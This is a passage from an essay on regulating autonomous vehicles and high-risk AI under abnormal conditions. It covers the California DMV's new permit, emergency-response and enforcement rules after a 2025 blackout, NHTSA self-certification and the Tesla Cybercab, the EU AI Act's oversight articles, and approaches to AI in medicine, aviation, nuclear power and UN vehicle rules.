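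Several of the subjects directly concern abnormal conditions. The company must describe what triggers a car's request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, and how it tests its incident plans, for instance with simulations or tabletop exercises. Other points are optional, such as how the company deals with unsafe scenarios it does not yet know about, which the description of testing "may" cover, and the expected fleet size, which the description of the service "may" give.

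A deployment permit has no expiry date, but the company needs approval from the California DMV before its cars drive in new areas, on new types of road, at new hours or more than 15 miles an hour faster. Approval requires an updated safety case and normally another 25,000 test miles. The DMV's list of changes that need approval does not include growing the fleet or installing a new version of the driving software, though the DMV can ask about either on its own initiative. Leaving out fleet size is a serious omission, because a staffing plan that works for a thousand cars can fail for several thousand.

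The DMV also relaxed its original demand for evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a company must describe how its evidence supports the safety case but need not submit all of it, since the material may be highly technical and voluminous. That is reasonable for a small agency, but it makes errors like the mismatched limits in SMIRK's safety case harder to find. The DMV can request more information and hire outside experts, so its chances of finding such errors depend largely on how often it does so.

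In California, whoever completes a plan or report for a deployment application must sign it under penalty of perjury. This strengthens accountability because a company, unlike SMIRK's industrial partners, cannot leave names off its claims.

### When a car cannot continue

The company must describe how a car comes to a controlled stop if its driving system fails dangerously, including how it moves a safe distance out of the traffic "to the extent practicable". This partly meets the minimum standard that Bryant Walker Smith wanted for stops. But the DMV kept the standard definition of a minimal risk condition, which a car stopped in a live lane can still satisfy. The duty also applies to system failures, so it may not cover a taxi waiting at a dark junction for a remote assistant to answer.

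The same problem affects the new quarterly reports on cars getting stranded, which the state calls vehicle immobilization. The California State Assembly lists what each report must contain, including how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars of the same make were stuck at the same time. Until now the DMV had learned of such events only from social media and the news.

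A stop counts as an immobilization only if the car is in a traffic lane, cannot continue driving, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person. In the December 2025 blackout, nearly all of Waymo's stalled cars eventually drove on by themselves, so this definition would exclude their stops from the reports, no matter how long they had blocked the road. A time limit, such as five minutes stopped in a traffic lane, would include them.

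Three duties on emergencies took effect on 1 July 2026:

- Staff who know the car's situation must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, on a dedicated line and through a voice link in the car.
- Those staff must be able to immobilize the car, let a firefighter or police officer move it, or make it move as directed.
- Within two minutes of an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area for cars to leave or avoid, the company must send that instruction to its fleet.

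The long waits on Waymo's hotline during the blackout would clearly have violated these limits. The limits do not set a deadline for moving a car.

The geofencing duty became weaker as the rules developed. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, published with the April 2025 proposal, defined an avoidance area as a place where driverless cars could not operate until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. The final text requires the company only to "issue direction to its fleet". Companies had complained that the original went beyond the state law behind it, and the DMV agreed. In its press release, the DMV still describes a stricter rule, under which cars must leave the zone and no more may enter. If a company's stalled cars received the instruction but could not obey it, the company would have a good argument that it had complied with the final text.

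### Notices, restrictions and suspensions

Police could not easily ticket a car with no driver. Since July, they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when they see its car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

The notice carries no fine or other penalty. As the California State Assembly points out, a human driver who collects enough tickets pays fines and loses her licence, but nobody has said what the DMV will do with repeated notices. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or hands it to the company's representative, so the DMV depends largely on the company to report its own violation. In other cases, the officer must send the DMV a copy.

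The notices could still be useful for counting violations. Austin's school district had to document Waymo's school bus violations itself. If California's police send notices consistently, the DMV will be able to spot repeated failures early, although it will learn little from them about rare failures that no officer witnesses.

The more important change is that the DMV can now restrict how a company operates. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and by June 2026 it had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily instead of closing the service. The DMV can now order a company to reduce its fleet, operate in a smaller area or for shorter hours, avoid certain weather, or put a person in the car. The company must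 submit data showing that it has dealt with the problem before the DMV lifts the restrictions.

A regulator whose only sanction is to shut a company down will hesitate to use it over a blocked street, so smaller sanctions may well lead to more enforcement. They also suit abnormal conditions better, because a company whose cars cannot handle floods could keep operating in dry weather while it works on the fault.

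The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it restricts or suspends a permit. It can act at once if a company has misrepresented safety information, as Cruise did, or if there is an imminent hazard. A hazard is imminent if it is substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury before the DMV can finish investigating. A blackout will usually be over before the DMV can issue an order, so these powers mainly help prevent a repeat.

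### How much the blackout changed

California's 30-second and two-minute limits predate the blackout. A 2024 law, AB 1777, required the emergency phone line, the geofencing messages and the notices of noncompliance. The DMV published its proposal on 25 April 2025. It took comments on a first revision from 3 to 18 December, and the blackout happened two days later. Only the second revision, open for comment from 21 January to 5 February 2026, came after the blackout.

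The California DMV says it changed its definitions mostly in response to industry requests and for consistency with existing law. Besides softening the geofencing rule, it dropped disengagement reports, in which companies listed every time a test car stopped driving itself. The DMV says these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, because they mixed real failures with precautions and routine handovers. Companies will instead report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably.

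The old figures were a poor basis for comparing companies, since a cautious safety driver made the software look worse. But the new measure may miss failures in which nothing malfunctions. If a safety driver brakes because the car has not detected two workers carrying a mirror, every part may have worked as built, and the company could argue that it has nothing to report. The DMV could insist on a broader reading, though, because its definition includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

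The rules may not last in their present form. The law firm Covington notes that some design requirements, such as the voice link, may conflict with federal authority over vehicle design. The Teamsters union has promised to sue, and state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the federal government does not approve the cars before sale. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, can later test them, demand documents and order a recall. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but include no general test of how driving software behaves. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has invited companies to publish safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary and NHTSA does not approve them. According to Covington, they tend to be high-level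 descriptions of the product.

Tesla's Cybercab, for example, has two seats and no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal. Tesla certified it and began offering rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. The next day NHTSA announced an audit of the "process and technical data" behind the certificate (ABC7 San Francisco, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*, 2026), when dozens of the cars were already on the streets.

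Self-certification lets a company introduce a new design without waiting years for an official to understand it, and the threat of a recall gives the company a reason to be careful. It works best when a standard is exact and anyone can measure the result, as when an auditor checks for a required mirror. Such an audit is a poor guide to how vehicles will behave in abnormal conditions, because a Cybercab could pass it without anyone asking what a thousand of them would do in a blackout.

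NHTSA relies mostly on investigating after something has gone wrong. One of its investigations of Tesla covers crashes in fog, sun glare and poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another covers crashes that Tesla apparently failed to report promptly. Late reports weaken the system further, because NHTSA does not approve cars in advance and so depends heavily on reports of harm.

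California's rules apply in addition to the federal ones. To deploy a car without manual controls in California, a company has to certify that the car meets the federal standards or show that it has an exemption, so a doubtful federal certification would be a problem there too.

### Five articles of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses more general language because its high-risk category includes systems as different as software that sorts job applications and software that helps run a power grid. Cars mostly fall outside the Act's high-risk duties, so a better example is the scan-reading software whose hospital switches to a scanner the software doesn't support.

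| Article | Who must act | Main duty | In the scanner case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Supplier | Identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | Consider that a hospital may connect a scanner missing from the manual |
| 14 | Supplier | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Let a radiologist understand its limits, reject its answers and stop it |
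| 15 | Supplier | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and make the system as resilient as possible to faults | State its accuracy in the manual, and perhaps make it refuse images from unlisted scanners |
| 26 | Hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers and monitor the system | Check the manual before the new scanner arrives |
| 72 | Supplier | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Notice that errors rise where hospitals change scanners |

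Misuse under Article 9 means any use outside the intended purpose that could result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Connecting the wrong scanner would very probably qualify. The supplier therefore cannot rely on its manual alone if a simple technical check would have prevented the error. The hospital is also accountable, because Article 26 requires it to follow the manual. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

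For failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the Act relies mainly on learning from the first case. Under Article 9, the supplier must take into account risks found through the monitoring required by Article 72, which helps later patients more than the first one affected. Article 15 goes somewhat further because it calls for resilience to faults in the system or its surroundings, which does not depend on listing each fault. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

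Under Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, the supplier has to provide a way to halt the system in a safe state and help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and the hospital has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, for instance by planting known errors. A hospital could therefore appoint a well-trained radiologist who is able to stop the system and still have little protection against its errors.

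None of these duties has been tested in practice, because the EU has postponed them and the logging rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It did so partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that are supposed to make words like "appropriate" concrete.

### Medicine, aviation, nuclear power and the UN

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical device that uses AI, it can also approve a predetermined change control plan for later changes to the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but it needs new approval for significant changes outside the plan. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency published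 its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

A plan could let a company retrain its software for reading medical scans to work with a new scanner, provided that the software still detects at least 95% of tumours on a fixed set of test images. The company therefore commits to a pass mark before it knows the result. Such a plan works only for changes someone can anticipate. A plan written in 2019 could have covered retraining on new patients, but it could hardly have specified the tests needed for a disease that did not yet exist.

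Aviation regulators are stricter about change. The guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in 2024 assumes that a machine-learning model stops learning before approval, so engineers assess the same version that flies. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed rules on AI trustworthiness, which cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that act on their own. Pilots and controllers therefore remain the fallback, so the approach relies heavily on people, who often miss what they do not expect.

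Nuclear regulators have mostly fitted AI into their existing rules. In September 2024, the Canadian, UK and US regulators published non-binding joint principles. These advise companies to consider how serious an AI failure would be and how much autonomy the system has, and to keep existing safety engineering around it. The older scheme of plant states can accommodate AI because it sets limits on harm regardless of what caused the event. If an AI adviser contributes to a loss of cooling, the plant must still stay within the limits for that accident.

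United Nations Regulation 157 is the existing rule for self-driving in a motorway lane. Under it, if the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then stops. This procedure depends on someone sitting in the driving seat. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft for automated driving more generally, based on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and reports from vehicles in use. The working party's parent forum planned to vote on the draft in June. The working party prepared versions for countries that approve vehicles before sale and for countries that rely on self-certification, such as the US.

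### Can anyone test an "appropriate" level of accuracy?

General duties are vague, so even a careful company cannot tell beforehand whether it has done enough. The AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, and California requires the absence of unreasonable risk, a term that Covington notes the rules do not define. This vagueness also lets a careless company claim that it has complied, and a regulator could exploit it to act against a company it dislikes.

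The AI Act partly addresses the vagueness of "appropriate" accuracy by making the supplier choose its own numbers. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance, and Article 15 requires the supplier to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. If the supplier states that the system detects 95% of tumours and it detects 80%, the shortfall is clear without deciding what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

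But a company that sets its own threshold may set a low one, or choose an average that hides failures on one make of scanner. The duty can be tested for rare conditions only if the regulator or a standard also requires separate figures for the conditions that matter and the number of cases behind each figure. Where there are too few cases for a useful figure, the company should have to say so and explain what protects people instead.

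General duties are also the only ones that can cover a hazard nobody has imagined. No regulator would have written a rule on mirrors before a driverless taxi encountered one. Negligence law has long relied on the word "reasonable", which judges have defined case by case, usually after someone was hurt. Under a permit system, a regulator can ask earlier what is reasonable, if it has the staff to read the answers.

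### Do detailed rules only cover the last accident?

A detailed rule, by contrast, is easy to check. Anyone can test the 30-second limit by calling and timing the answer. If inspectors made 60 calls at random times and staff answered every one within 30 seconds, the 3/n rule would support a claim that at most 5% of such calls exceed the limit. Regular test calls might have exposed the weakness of Waymo's hotline before the blackout.

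Companies will put their effort into whatever the rule measures. A company that hires more people to answer the phone can meet the limit while its cars remain in the road. How it handles calls on ordinary nights is also little evidence of how it will handle them when every dispatcher in the city calls at once. A drill with many calls and many stalled cars would be the relevant test, but California lets the company choose what kind of exercise to run and sets no pass mark.

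An incident in San Francisco gives some support to the complaint that rules address only the last accident. The emergency duties had applied for three days when traffic after the 4 July fireworks trapped dozens of Waymo cars. A faster phone line may have helped individual crews, but it could not recharge a car or clear the road. Even the geofencing rule is a poor fit for this event, because the DMV defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence, and the city knew the date of the fireworks.

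Rules can also remain in force after they stop being useful. California required disengagement reports for years before the DMV concluded that they revealed little about safety. A test-mileage requirement may also become outdated if simulation improves, and it already favours companies that can afford the testing.

This is a reason to write detailed rules about results rather than equipment, and to review them at fixed intervals. For example, a limit on how long a car may block a lane would apply during a blackout, a flood or a fireworks display, without requiring any particular technology. Like most safety rules, though, it would address a kind of harm that has already happened, so the regulator would still need the general duty to cover kinds that have not happened yet.
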